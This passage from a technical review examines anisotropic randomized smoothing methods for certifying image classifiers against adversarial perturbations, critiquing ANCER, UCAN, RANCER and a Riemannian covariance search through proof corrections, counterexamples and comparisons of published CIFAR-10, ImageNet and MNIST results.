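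In many attacks, the system never receives the clean input. If someone alters a photograph before uploading it, ANCER's memory has no entry for the original to compare the answer with. With fixed noise, a certificate at x guarantees g's prediction at every nearby point, even if no one has ever submitted x. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore estimates how often the system would resist attacks on new images. For ANCER, it applies to images that the system received in clean form first.

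The experiments provide little evidence about this risk. Alfarra and colleagues never found two test images with different predictions and overlapping regions. Eiras and colleagues report few overlaps, and no image inside a region of another class. They cautiously count the system as abstaining whenever two regions overlap. Their reported figures are thus close to what the per-input certificates alone would give, and the order of the test images hardly affects them.

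But test images are far apart. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.2 in every colour value, the L2 distance between them is 11, while ANCER's average enclosed radius on CIFAR-10 was less than 1.5. Conflicts between such images would probably be rare even if every region contained points where the deployed classifier gives another answer. Searching each region for those points, with the noise recomputed at every step, would be a much better test.

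### The cost of remembering

The memory and the time for the checks grow in proportion to the number of answered queries. Each entry stores the image and its σ_i, which take about 1.2 megabytes for an ImageNet image at four bytes per number, so a million queries fill more than a terabyte. An ellipsoid tilted away from the pixel axes needs more. The published run times are averages over test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images, and they do not measure how the system would perform after a year of use.

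Eiras and colleagues note that operators update their models regularly and should reset the memory each time. They also suggest k-d trees, which sort stored points so that a search can skip most of them, but these trees usually lose this advantage in spaces with thousands of dimensions. They consider ANCER suitable for offline use, where speed is not critical.

ANCER also makes prediction slower, regardless of the size of the memory. With fixed noise, an operator can certify a sample of inputs once and then predict with about 100 noisy copies per query, which takes roughly a tenth of a second on ImageNet at the speed Eiras and colleagues measured. ANCER uses the same procedure for prediction and certification, so every query takes the full 147 seconds. If several servers share the work, they must also share one memory, because servers with separate memories can give different answers inside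 the same region.

### UCAN's claim that no memory is needed

Hong and colleagues argue that UCAN's per-image noise is sound without any of this. They say that earlier methods let the noise depend on both the input and the perturbation, whereas UCAN computes μ(x) and σ(x) from the clean input alone and keeps them for every perturbed version. They say this removes the need for ANCER's memory. Their Theorem 7 states that g returns A at x + δ whenever δ, divided entry by entry by σ(x), is within the isotropic radius.

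The proof contains an algebra mistake. It defines the transformation h(z) = σ(x)·z + μ(x) and treats h(x + ε) as the noisy input x + σ(x)·ε + μ(x). But h also scales the image, so the result is σ(x)·x + σ(x)·ε + μ(x). If every σ_i were 0.5 and μ(x) were 0, the noisy copies would be centred on an image half as bright. A later step also scales the perturbation, replacing δ with σ(x)·δ.

The offset μ′ = μ + x − Σx, where Σ is the paper's matrix of scales, fixes this mistake. The paper's appendix already uses it to prove the general transformation theorem. The terms x − Σx cancel the unwanted scaling of the image, and a step of δ/σ(x) in the old units becomes a step of δ in the new ones. With this offset, the proof of Theorem 7 works for any fixed σ(x) and μ(x).

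The more serious problem is how the proof defines g(x + δ). The proof adds noise with parameters σ(x) and μ(x) to the perturbed input, so its g is the frozen classifier. UCAN's prediction algorithm gets its noise parameters by passing its input to the noise generator, so for the input x + δ it samples with σ(x + δ) and μ(x + δ). It can't use σ(x) and μ(x) because it doesn't receive the clean input x, and a system that had x could classify it directly.

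ANCER also computes the noise from the input alone and keeps it fixed while certifying that input. It uses its memory to handle later queries, which Theorem 7 does not address. In the counterexample, the theorem correctly certifies that the classifier with fixed noise returns A up to 0.845, but an algorithm that recomputes the noise returns B at 0.8.

Hong and colleagues also argue that randomized smoothing always depends on the clean input, because it estimates p_A there. With fixed noise, only the estimate depends on x. The classifier g is the same function for every input, which is why a measurement at x constrains its output at x + δ.

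UCAN's mean network could do the classifying, and the frozen and deployed classifiers would then differ greatly. Suppose the network contains an ordinary, undefended classifier that sorts CIFAR-10-sized images into two classes, A and B. The network adds a fixed pattern to images classified as A and subtracts it from images classified as B. Half of the pattern's entries are +1 and half are −1. Every σ_i is 1. The base classifier f multiplies its input by the pattern, entry by entry, and returns A if the sum of the products is positive. The offset contributes +3,072 or −3,072 to this sum. The noise contributes a term with a standard deviation of only 55, and a valid image contributes at most 1,536 in either direction. Practically all noisy copies therefore get the class that the undefended classifier chose, and the procedure certifies the largest radius that sampling allows, about 3.8, at every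 input.

Theorem 7 holds here because the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every valid image when the offset is held fixed. But the deployed system is exactly as easy to fool as the undefended network inside it. UCAN's limit on the offsets permits values arbitrarily close to the ones in this example, although there is no evidence that its trained generator works this way. The example shows only that a system can have a large radius under Theorem 7 and still have no robustness.

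The claim does hold if the noise parameters come from a trusted clean image and stay fixed for every copy checked against it. A system might register a reference image, store σ(x) and μ(x), and later use them to classify copies that may have been altered. It would have to match each copy to its reference reliably, without letting an attacker influence the match. This is useful, but it still requires memory to store the parameters for each reference. The certificate can also describe f near one image under one particular noise distribution. Certified accuracy then averages over 10,000 frozen classifiers, one for each CIFAR-10 test image, and is not a property of any single deployable system.

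### Noise that does not depend on the input

Hong and colleagues note that UCAN's fixed patterns and its dataset-wide noise avoid the problem. Every image gets the same σ_i and μ_i, so the frozen and deployed classifiers are identical, and the ellipsoid theorem applies to queries in any order without a memory. The training data can determine the noise's shape, and the mean can be nonzero, as long as neither the shape nor the mean changes with the query.

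A system could choose each image's noise shape from a short list, which is a compromise between one shape for all images and a new shape for each. The theorem requires Σ to be constant only over the region it certifies, the same condition *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses for isotropic noise. If a proof shows that the choice of shape stays the same for every perturbation in some set, the certificate holds for the part of the ellipsoid inside that set. In the counterexample, the choice stays at σ₁ = 0.5 up to a distance of about 0.37, so the certificate is valid that far.

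The selector could itself be a smoothed classifier with fixed noise, which would provide the proof. But if that noise is isotropic, the selector's certified set is a ball, which cuts off the ellipsoid's long axes at the ball's radius. To avoid this, the selector would need noise that is stronger along those axes and the same for every image.

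## How much do per-dimension noise shapes gain in experiments?

The largest reported gains, in both L2 radius and volume, come from shaping the noise separately for each image. Those certificates are valid only with a memory of earlier queries or a trusted clean image. When every image gets the same noise shape, the reported gains in L2 radius are small or absent, and the gains in volume are hard to separate from the effect of changing the noise's overall strength.

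### ANCER against isotropic noise

Eiras and colleagues certified the same networks in three ways. The first kept σ at its training value for every image. The second used Alfarra and colleagues' search for the best isotropic σ for each image. The third, ANCER, started from that σ and let the noise level vary across dimensions. None of these methods retrained the networks, so the difference between the second and third results nearly isolates the effect of the noise's shape.

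For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, at σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. For ImageNet, they used existing ResNet50 networks trained at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 500 ImageNet images. Each certificate used 100,000 noise samples and had a failure probability of 0.001.

The table shows their best results across the training values of σ. "Noise" is Cohen and colleagues' method of training on noisy images, and MACER is Zhai and colleagues' method, which directly rewards a large certified radius. The columns from 0 to 2.0 give certified accuracy in percent at each L2 radius.

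| Training | Certification | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Average radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | Fixed σ | 86 | 51 | 27 | 14 | 6 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| | Isotropic σ per image | 82 | 62 | 39 | 24 | 14 | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| | ANCER | 86 | 77 | 53 | 31 | 17 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | Fixed σ | 87 | 59 | 37 | 24 | 14 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| | Isotropic σ per image | 88 | 66 | 40 | 17 | 9 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
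| | ANCER | 84 | 67 | 34 | 15 | 11 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, noise | Fixed σ | 70 | 56 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| | Isotropic σ per image | 71 | 59 | 46 | 36 | 24 | 1.234 | 1.234 |
| | ANCER | 70 | 70 | 62 | 61 | 42 | 1.810 | 1.981 |

ANCER's L2 figures use only the ball inside each ellipsoid. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise, choosing σ for each image raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 11 points, and varying the noise across dimensions adds another 15. On ImageNet, the same two steps add 3 and 11 points. For adversarially trained networks, ANCER's average certified radius is larger than that of per-image isotropic noise by 21% on CIFAR-10 and 27% on ImageNet.

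The MACER networks are the exception. On these, ANCER certifies fewer images than either isotropic method at radius 1.0, and at radius 1.5 it certifies 15% of images, compared with 24% for fixed σ. Its average radius is still the highest of the three, partly because of how Eiras and colleagues combined the networks.

### Results for individual networks

The combined averages are higher than the average of any single network. On CIFAR-10, the best fixed-σ network with noise training averages 0.497, compared with 0.722 in the table. Eiras and colleagues describe the figures as the top results across σ. Judging by the ImageNet results, they probably picked the best network separately for each image. They used Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet networks, the best of which certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 in the original paper, but their combined figure is 56%. At radii 2.0 and 3.0, which only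 the σ = 1.0 network can reach with fixed noise, both papers report 19% and 12%.

If this reading is right, no deployable system achieves the combined figures, because choosing the network for each image requires knowing which one classifies it correctly. Picking the best of several results also favours methods whose results vary more between networks. The averages for individual CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise avoid both problems.

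| Training σ | Fixed σ | Isotropic σ per image | ANCER, enclosed ball | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.263 | 0.299 | 0.447 | 0.676 |
| 0.25 | 0.402 | 0.440 | 0.656 | 0.873 |
| 0.50 | 0.492 | 0.563 | 0.814 | 0.998 |
| 1.00 | 0.497 | 0.824 | 1.025 | 1.163 |

ANCER performs best in every row. Most of the improvement in radius comes from the noise's shape for the three networks trained with weaker noise, and from adjusting the noise's strength for the σ = 1.0 network.

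With MACER training, the picture changes.

| Training σ | Fixed σ | Isotropic σ per image | ANCER, enclosed ball | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.363 | 0.620 |
| 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.461 | 0.424 | 0.581 |
| 0.50 | 0.570 | 0.641 | 0.560 | 0.705 |
| 1.00 | 0.668 | 0.393 | 0.561 | 0.609 |

ANCER's average radius is lower than that of fixed noise on three of the four networks, although its combined average is 17% higher. At σ = 1.0, even its proxy radius is lower. The isotropic search does worse than ANCER on that network, although it could have matched fixed noise by leaving σ unchanged. The search optimizes class probabilities averaged over 100 samples, while certification counts votes, so a step that improves the search objective can reduce the certified radius. ANCER then starts from this poor σ and cannot go below it.

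The extra computing time is manageable on test sets of this size. ANCER takes 69% longer than fixed σ per CIFAR-10 image with ResNet18 and 34% longer per ImageNet image. With WideResNet40, which Eiras and colleagues used for L1 certificates, the time rises from 7.4 to 11.5 seconds. Using the extra ImageNet time for more noise samples would raise the sampling limit on the margin by only about 2%, so a successful search is a much better use of that time.

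### Why the enclosed ball can grow

ANCER mainly maximizes the volume of its ellipsoid, but the ball inside the ellipsoid also grows, mostly because the margins are larger. Better alignment with the decision boundary, which Eiras and colleagues suggest as the reason, cannot fully explain this, because ANCER only adds noise and extra noise never raises a linear classifier's margin.

A standard property of Gaussian noise shows what else is needed. If the variance σ_i² increases slightly, p_A changes at a rate equal to half its second derivative in dimension i:

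∂p_A/∂(σ_i²) = ½ · ∂²p_A/∂x_i².

Extra noise therefore raises p_A in dimensions where p_A curves upwards at x, and lowers it where p_A curves downwards. For a linear classifier whose value at the input is m, and whose value has standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw) under the noise, p_A is Φ(m/s). Its second derivative in dimension i is −(w_i²/s²)·(m/s)·φ(m/s), where φ is the standard normal density. This is never positive while A is ahead, so extra noise cannot raise p_A in any dimension. With a nonlinear classifier, p_A can curve upwards in some dimensions, and ANCER's search can put extra noise there.

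For example, suppose a classifier returns A when the second entry is between −1 and 1 and the first entry is not between 0.2 and 0.7, and returns B otherwise. At the input (0, 0), the best isotropic noise has σ of about 0.63 and certifies a radius of 0.28. Raising σ₁ to 2 while keeping σ₂ at 0.63 spreads the noisy copies over a wider range, so the share that land in the narrow band of B falls from 24% to 10%. The margin rises from 0.45 to 0.85, and the certified ellipse has semi-axes of 1.69 and 0.53. Increasing σ₁ alone therefore nearly doubles the radius of the largest certified disc, from 0.28 to 0.53.

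It is unclear whether deep networks gain in this way. ANCER's search favours whichever class is ahead, right or wrong, and has thousands of σ_i to adjust, so it may be finding noise patterns that push the network towards that class largely regardless of the original image.

The ImageNet results give some reason to suspect this. ANCER's certified accuracy is 70% at both radius 0 and radius 0.5, so almost every correctly classified image has a radius of at least 0.5. For the network with training σ = 0.25, the average radius is 0.653. At most about 70% of images contribute to that average, so the mean among them is at least 0.93, close to the maximum of 0.95 that isotropic noise of 0.25 can certify. Unless the smallest σ_i was often well above 0.25, the network must have given the same class to nearly all noisy copies of most correctly classified images. Eiras and colleagues do not report the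 margins of misclassified images. If those grew just as much, the search would be increasing the network's confidence in general rather than finding directions that are safe for the correct class.

### The same comparison in the L1 norm

With uniform noise and L1 certificates, the certified region's volume can grow while the ball it encloses barely changes. Eiras and colleagues used the training method from *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang et al., 2020) at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

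| Dataset | Fixed σ | Isotropic σ per image | ANCER, enclosed L1 ball | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.980 | 1.104 |
| ImageNet | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 1.513 |

On ImageNet, unequal noise doubles the average proxy radius from 0.729 to 1.513 but adds only 0.001 to the average L1 radius. The guarantee against an attacker limited by the L1 norm is therefore practically unchanged, and the extra volume only helps against other perturbations. On 97% of images, ANCER's L1 radius was no smaller than the isotropic ones, so its region contains theirs and the extra volume adds protection without removing any.

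The margin may have had little room to grow here, since it cannot exceed 1 for uniform noise. With fixed noise, 63% of ImageNet images had a certified radius of at least 0.75 and none reached 1.0, so many were probably already close to the maximum.

The two measures differed most for the ImageNet network trained with the least noise. Its average radius stayed at 0.233, while its proxy radius reached 1.421, higher than for the networks trained with two or four times as much noise. This network therefore ranks first by volume alone but last by L1 radius.

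Eiras and colleagues also describe their CIFAR-10 results at L1 radii 0.5 and 1.0 as state of the art. At radius 1.0, ANCER's certified accuracy is 63%, and Hong and colleagues list 62% for Yang and colleagues' method. At radius 1.5, ANCER reaches 6% and Yang and colleagues' method 55%. Yang and colleagues had used 15 noise levels up to 3.5, and Eiras and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat the higher ones.

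### UCAN's three kinds of noise

Hong and colleagues tested UCAN's fixed patterns, dataset-wide noise and per-image noise against Cohen and colleagues' method with σ = 1. They used a two-layer network for MNIST, a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet. Unlike ANCER's networks, these were trained on images with the new noise.

For the first two kinds of noise, Hong and colleagues give the results only as plots and descriptions.

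| Noise | L2 radius | ALM (proxy radius) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Slight gain, but a loss on CIFAR-10 | Better than isotropic noise |
| Dataset-wide | Modest gain | Large gain, with values up to 6 on MNIST |
| Per image | Largest gain | Largest gain overall |

The columns differ as the theory predicts, because weaker noise on important pixels reduces the L2 radius unless the margin rises enough to compensate.

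Part of the gain on MNIST could come from the strength of the noise rather than its shape. With 100,000 samples, isotropic noise of σ = 1 cannot certify a radius above 3.8, so an ALM of 6 requires the geometric mean of the σ_i to be at least 1.57. Hong and colleagues let the dataset-wide generator use a different noise limit for each dataset but kept the isotropic baseline at σ = 1, and handwritten digits may tolerate much stronger isotropic noise too. Hong and colleagues also describe the improvement as up to sixfold, although 6 is only about 1.6 times the baseline's maximum.

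### Where the "up to 182.6%" comes from

The UCAN paper's headline figure is a 182.6% relative gain in the share of CIFAR-10 images certified, using per-image noise. At L2 radius 2.25, UCAN certifies 65% of images, 42 percentage points more than the 23% certified by the best earlier method in the comparison. That method, from Wang and colleagues' *Pretrain-to-Finetune Adversarial Training via Sample-wise Randomized Smoothing* (2020), uses isotropic noise and searches a grid of values for the best σ for each image.

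The table compares certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent. The ANCER figures are those that Eiras and colleagues published for networks with noise training.

| Radius or ALM | Wang and colleagues | ANCER, L2 radius | UCAN, L2 radius | UCAN, ALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 | 77 | 81 | 82 |
| 1.0 | 45 | 53 | 77 | 74 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 31 | 73 | 68 |
| 2.0 | 27 | 17 | 68 | 61 |
| 2.25 | 23 | Not reported | 65 | 57 |

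Hong and colleagues elsewhere present the 182.6% as an improvement over ANCER and its successor, but neither has a result at radius 2.25. The ANCER row in their table contains the weaker MACER figures, such as 67% at radius 0.5 instead of 77%. The percentage gains they report at radii 0.5 and 1.0 nevertheless match ANCER's stronger figures. At radius 0.25, they report a 2.5% gain for UCAN even though ANCER's 85% is higher than UCAN's 83%.

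The largest relative gain in accuracy on MNIST is 142.5%, from 40% to 97% at radius 2.25. The 121.1% gain on ImageNet compares UCAN's accuracy at an ALM of 3.5 (42%) with an isotropic method's accuracy at an L2 radius of 3.5 (19%), and these are different measures. At an L2 radius of 3.5, UCAN reaches 38%, double the isotropic method's accuracy. ANCER's published L2 results on ImageNet are higher than UCAN's at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, for example 70% against 62% at radius 0.5.

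In UCAN's CIFAR-10 table, from 1.0 upwards, fewer images pass a given value in ALM than in L2 radius. A single system could not produce this result, because an ellipsoid's ALM is never smaller than its L2 radius. The two columns must therefore come from different systems, presumably one trained with the loss that rewards the average σ_i and one with the loss that rewards the smallest. If so, training for volume produced less volume at these values than training for radius, since the system with the better L2 radii would also have passed more images in ALM.

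### How unequal is UCAN's per-image noise?

Unequal noise probably contributes little to UCAN's largest certificates on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues' results for L1 perturbations allow a check. For Gaussian noise, they use the same formula for the L1 and L2 radii, min σ_i times the margin. UCAN certifies 47% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 3.5 and none at 4.0.

The per-image generator keeps every σ_i below 1, and sampling keeps the margin below about 3.8. A radius of 3.5 is therefore possible only if every σ_i is above about 0.92 and p_A is at least 0.9997, so the noise is nearly isotropic for images that reach this radius. Even if the smallest σ_i were 0.92 and almost all the others 1, the proxy radius would exceed the L2 radius by less than 9%.

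Such strong noise hides much of a CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues' network classifies only 47% of images correctly and certifies 14% at radius 1.5. Under similarly strong noise, UCAN's votes would be nearly unanimous on almost half of the test images.

Retraining on the new noise can hardly explain this, since Cohen and colleagues also trained on the noise they used. The mean offsets are a more likely explanation, because they can give the classifier information about the clean image that the noise would otherwise hide. Hong and Hong's 2022 method also shifts the mean for each image, so its gains can't be attributed to unequal variances until the method is tested without the shifts.

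### Which gains come from the shape?

The available comparisons each change several things at once, and those things differ between comparisons. The last column gives the change in CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 where a paper reports it.

| Comparison | New noise depends on the image? | Classifier trained on the new noise? | Mean shifted? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ to isotropic σ per image | Yes | No | No | 51% to 62% |
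| Isotropic σ per image to ANCER | Yes | No | No | 62% to 77% |
| Fixed σ to ANCER's average shape | No | No | No | 35% to 21% |
| Isotropic noise to UCAN's fixed pattern | No | Yes | No | A loss on CIFAR-10 |
| Isotropic noise to UCAN's dataset-wide noise | No | Yes | Yes | Modest gain |
| Isotropic noise to UCAN's per-image noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | 43% to 81% |

(The "modest gain" is Hong and colleagues' description of the L2 results in general, not a figure for this radius.)

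ANCER provides the best evidence that the shape of the noise itself matters. The second row compares two methods that both adapt the noise to each image and use the same networks, and the gain is substantial. But the gain comes from shapes fitted to individual images, and the MACER results show that it depends on the network.

Counting only noise chosen before deployment excludes all of ANCER's main results, the isotropic per-image baselines and UCAN's main figures. The third row is the only test of a fixed shape with published numbers. When Eiras and colleagues tried the averaged noise on a network trained only on isotropic noise, the average radius fell from 0.565 to 0.329, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 fell from 25% to 14%.

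UCAN's fixed patterns and dataset-wide noise both give ordinary certificates that need no memory. Their effect on the L2 radius ranges from a loss to a modest gain. The improvement in volume looks more robust because it appears for both kinds of noise, but its size is uncertain, since the isotropic baseline used only one noise level. A fair test would train isotropic networks at several values of σ and networks with fixed anisotropic noise at several overall strengths, then compare the best of each on L2 radius and volume.

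## What is gained by tilting the ellipsoid away from the pixel axes?

Diagonal noise gives each colour value its own variance but keeps the values independent, so the axes of the certified ellipsoid are parallel to the pixel axes. Such an ellipsoid fits badly when a safe direction combines many pixels. Brightening a whole image, for example, changes every colour value by the same amount. The ellipsoid extends r/√(mean of 1/σ_i²) in that direction, so extending it further requires stronger noise in most dimensions, which also hides the differences between pixels that the classifier needs.

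Correlated noise can lengthen the ellipsoid in a direction the classifier ignores, even when that direction is not a pixel axis. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has a weight of +1 on half of the colour values and −1 on the other half, so it ignores overall brightness. The weights are equal in size, so the best diagonal noise is isotropic. If we start with isotropic noise with σ = 0.5 and add one further random number, with standard deviation 0.1, to every colour value, Σ has 0.26 on its diagonal and 0.01 everywhere else. The shared number cancels in the classifier's sum, so p_A and the margin stay the same, but the ellipsoid becomes 11 times as long in the brightness direction.

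### Unbounded volume for a linear classifier

Any direction parallel to a linear boundary can be lengthened in the same way. Let the noise have standard deviation s along the weight vector w and τ in every direction perpendicular to w. Only the noise along w affects the classifier's value, so the margin is r = m/(s‖w‖). The ellipsoid has one semi-axis of length m/‖w‖, which reaches the boundary exactly, and d − 1 semi-axes of length (τ/s)·m/‖w‖. Its proxy radius is

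R̃ = (m/‖w‖)·(τ/s)^((d−1)/d),

which grows without limit as τ increases. For w = (1, 4) and m = 1, the figures are as follows.

| Noise | Semi-axes | Proxy radius | Enclosed ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.243 and 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Best diagonal shape | 0.707 and 0.177 | 0.354 | 0.177 |
| Tilted, τ = 10s | 2.43 and 0.243 | 0.767 | 0.243 |
| Tilted, τ = 100s | 24.3 and 0.243 | 2.43 | 0.243 |

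The diagonal shape gains volume by reducing the L2 radius, while the tilted shapes contain the whole isotropic disc. As τ grows, the tilted region approaches the full strip between the boundary and its mirror image on the other side of x.

This also means that maximizing the volume is no longer a usable objective. With diagonal noise and no zero weights, the linear classifier has a largest ellipsoid, and under ANCER's containment condition it is the disc. With a full covariance matrix, containment holds for every τ above s and there is no largest ellipsoid. A deep network's curved boundary may stop the growth, but a method shouldn't rely on that. It can instead cap the noise or count only the volume that valid images occupy.

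### RANCER's use of curvature

Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *RANCER*, extend ANCER to tilted ellipsoids. Searching for the best axes directly would mean optimizing a matrix with over nine million entries for every CIFAR-10 image, so they take the axes from the curvature of the network's loss and optimize only the noise along each axis. (Their formulas treat the same quantities sometimes as variances and sometimes as standard deviations. Here σ_j is the standard deviation along axis j.)

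1. Compute the Hessian H of the loss at x, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in every direction.
2. Decompose H into its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
3. Start with every σ_j equal to σ₀, the best isotropic noise level for x.
4. Draw independent noise with these standard deviations, rotate it by U, add it to the image, and average the network's outputs over many draws.
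5. Change the σ_j in the direction that increases the proxy radius.
6. Clip each σ_j to the range from σ₀(1 − γ₁) to σ₀(1 + γ₂), and return to step 4.

The clipping provides the limit that the linear classifier needs. It also differs from ANCER's rule, which never lets the noise fall below the isotropic level. Rumezhak and colleagues also tried using the Hessian's eigenvalues as the noise strengths, both as final values and as a starting point, but both versions added too much noise and gave worse results.

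The noise has covariance A = UΣ̂Uᵀ, where Σ̂ is diagonal and contains the σ_j². The general ellipsoid theorem then certifies every δ with

√(δᵀUΣ̂⁻¹Uᵀδ) ≤ r.

The paper's printed condition, √(δᵀΣ̂⁻¹δ) ≤ r, leaves out the rotation. It is correct if δ is measured along the Hessian's axes, but it describes the wrong ellipsoid if δ is measured in pixel values. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.25 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1.0 along (1, −1), and a linear classifier with w = (1, 1) has a margin of r = 2.33. The classifier's value at the input is 0.82, so the perturbation (0, −2), which lowers it by 2, changes the class. The printed formula gives this perturbation a scaled length of 2.0, which is less than r and would certify it, while the correct formula gives 5.8. The omission doesn't affect the radii in the paper's tables, because rotating an ellipsoid changes neither its volume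 nor the largest ball inside it.

As a per-input method, RANCER needs ANCER's memory of earlier queries, and the overlap test becomes harder. Let M₁ and M₂ be the covariance matrices of the stored and new ellipsoids, each multiplied by its squared margin, and let a and b be the centres. In its general form, the function that ANCER's test tries to make negative is

K(t) = 1 − (b − a)ᵀ(M₁/t + M₂/(1 − t))⁻¹(b − a).

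For diagonal matrices, this reduces to ANCER's sum, which takes a few thousand operations. For full matrices, each value of t requires solving 3,072 simultaneous equations, which takes roughly ten billion operations. When shrinking a region that overlaps a stored one, the equation for the nearest point involves only the stored ellipsoid's matrix, so it has the same simple form as in ANCER when written in that ellipsoid's own axes.

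### Does high curvature mark the directions that need more noise?

Rumezhak and colleagues argue for adding more noise in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. They cite earlier findings that classifiers are less robust along these directions, and reason that extra smoothing there will make the smoothed classifier more robust. The linear classifier does not support this. Its sensitive direction is w, and raising the noise s along w does not change the ellipsoid's extent in that direction, m/‖w‖, but shortens all its other axes.

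ANCER suggests that the ellipsoid gains more from directions in which the loss curves little. In the CIFAR-10 image it examined, the ellipsoid had an advantage over the ball in the plane that included the least curved direction, but almost none in the plane of the two most curved directions. Increasing the noise in one dimension raises p_A only if p_A curves upwards there, and p_A usually curves downwards where the loss curves sharply upwards.

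RANCER's two-dimensional illustration of a valley of low loss around an input is hard to reconcile with the argument. The paper calls the first eigenvector the safe direction, in which the ellipse will grow, but the caption gives this eigenvector the largest eigenvalue. Curvature in a valley is highest across the floor, towards the walls, and lowest along the floor. Either the labels are swapped or the safe direction is the one with low curvature.

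The argument may do no harm in practice, because the Hessian sets only the axes and the optimizer decides how much noise each one gets. The axes are a bigger concern. The experiments use a ResNet18, which in its standard form has ReLU units. These replace negative values with zero, so the network's raw class scores are piecewise linear in the input. If the loss is cross-entropy, all of its curvature at almost every input then comes from the final step that turns ten scores into probabilities, and the Hessian has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. (This follows from the network's structure, and Rumezhak and colleagues do not discuss it.) The other 3,063 eigenvectors can be any perpendicular directions in a subspace where the loss has no curvature, so the numerical routine determines which ones are used. The certificate remains valid, but nearly all of the ellipsoid's axes would carry no information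 about the network.

### RANCER's results on CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy in percent at each L2 radius, followed by the averages and the time per image.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Average radius | Average proxy radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ | 56 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4.2 |
| Isotropic σ per image | 38 | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.9 |
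| ANCER | 75 | 43 | 22 | 7 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 7.65 |
| RANCER | 81 | 48 | 28 | 11 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 19.1 |

RANCER raises accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 48% and takes 2.5 times as long as ANCER. Much of the extra time goes into computing and decomposing the Hessian. These steps also use so much memory that Rumezhak and colleagues could process only four images at a time on their 8-gigabyte GPU, compared with 128 for ANCER. They report 82% accuracy at radius 0.25 in the text but 81% in the L2 table. The 82% probably came from the table of proxy radii, where the same figure appears.

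The baselines are far below those Eiras and colleagues published. ANCER's combined result at radius 0.5 was 77%, against 43% here, probably because the newer comparison uses only the network trained with σ = 0.12. On that network, the original average radius was 0.447 for ANCER and 0.263 for fixed noise. This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Fixed noise of 0.12 with 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius of 0.5 for any image, yet the table lists 1%. The isotropic search also does worse than fixed noise here, though it did better in the original experiments. If the explanation is right, the results show an improvement on one network trained with weak noise, but not whether tilting helps the networks that certify larger radii.

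It is also unclear whether the tilt caused the improvement. The average radius rose by about 15% and the average proxy radius by 11%, so the ellipsoids became slightly less stretched relative to the balls inside them. If the new axes had let the region extend much further in safe directions, we would expect the ellipsoids to be more stretched. RANCER also changed the limits on the noise and dropped ANCER's extra term for the enclosed ball. Running RANCER with the same limits but with the pixel axes, and again with random axes, would show how much the Hessian contributes.

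### Searching over all covariance matrices

Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon (2022), in *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification*, optimize the axes along with the noise strengths. They object that ANCER's result depends on the coordinate system. If we rotate the data in pixel space, which mixes the colour values rather than turning the picture, and adjust the classifier to match, the problem is unchanged but ANCER finds different diagonal ellipsoids. A search over all covariance matrices has no preferred axes, so its ellipsoids should rotate with the data.

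The difficulty is that an ordinary gradient step can leave the set of valid matrices. Covariance matrices must have positive eigenvalues, and adding an update to one can make an eigenvalue negative. Labarbarie and colleagues therefore treat the set as a curved surface and move along it. If C is the current matrix and Δ the proposed change, the new matrix is

C^(1/2)·exp(C^(−1/2)ΔC^(−1/2))·C^(1/2).

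The matrix exponential of a symmetric matrix always has positive eigenvalues, so every step gives a valid result. The algorithm multiplies standard noise by C, so C is the square root of Σ and its eigenvalues correspond to ANCER's σ_i. The objective is otherwise the same as ANCER's relaxed objective, with the isotropic noise level as a lower limit on every eigenvalue.

They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5 and certified the whole test set. Their method certified more images than ANCER at almost every proxy radius, except at small radii when σ = 0.12. The gap was largest above a proxy radius of 3, where no other method certified many images.

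The linear classifier example predicts this sort of gain. The eigenvalues have no upper limit, so the search can keep adding noise in directions that don't affect the network's output. Labarbarie and colleagues set κ, the weight on the enclosed ball, to 10⁻⁶, compared with 2 for ANCER, and report only proxy radii. The classifier might be no more robust than before to an attacker limited by L2 length. Labarbarie and colleagues also omit the factor ½ from the margin in their certificate. If their code does the same, every radius is twice what the theorem allows, though the ranking of the methods would probably not change.

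The search takes a lot of computation because it uses 20,000 noisy copies in each of 100 steps, or two million per image. Smaller samples gave unstable results. Labarbarie and colleagues expect the search to be feasible on CIFAR-10 but very challenging on ImageNet. They describe no memory step and assume an attack targets the classifier with the noise already chosen for the clean image, so their figures are for frozen classifiers.

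### The cost of a full matrix

A per-input method with a memory must store the matrix for every query it answers. The table shows how much space three ways of storing the noise shape take, at four bytes per number. In the middle column, noise is correlated only within 8×8-pixel patches.

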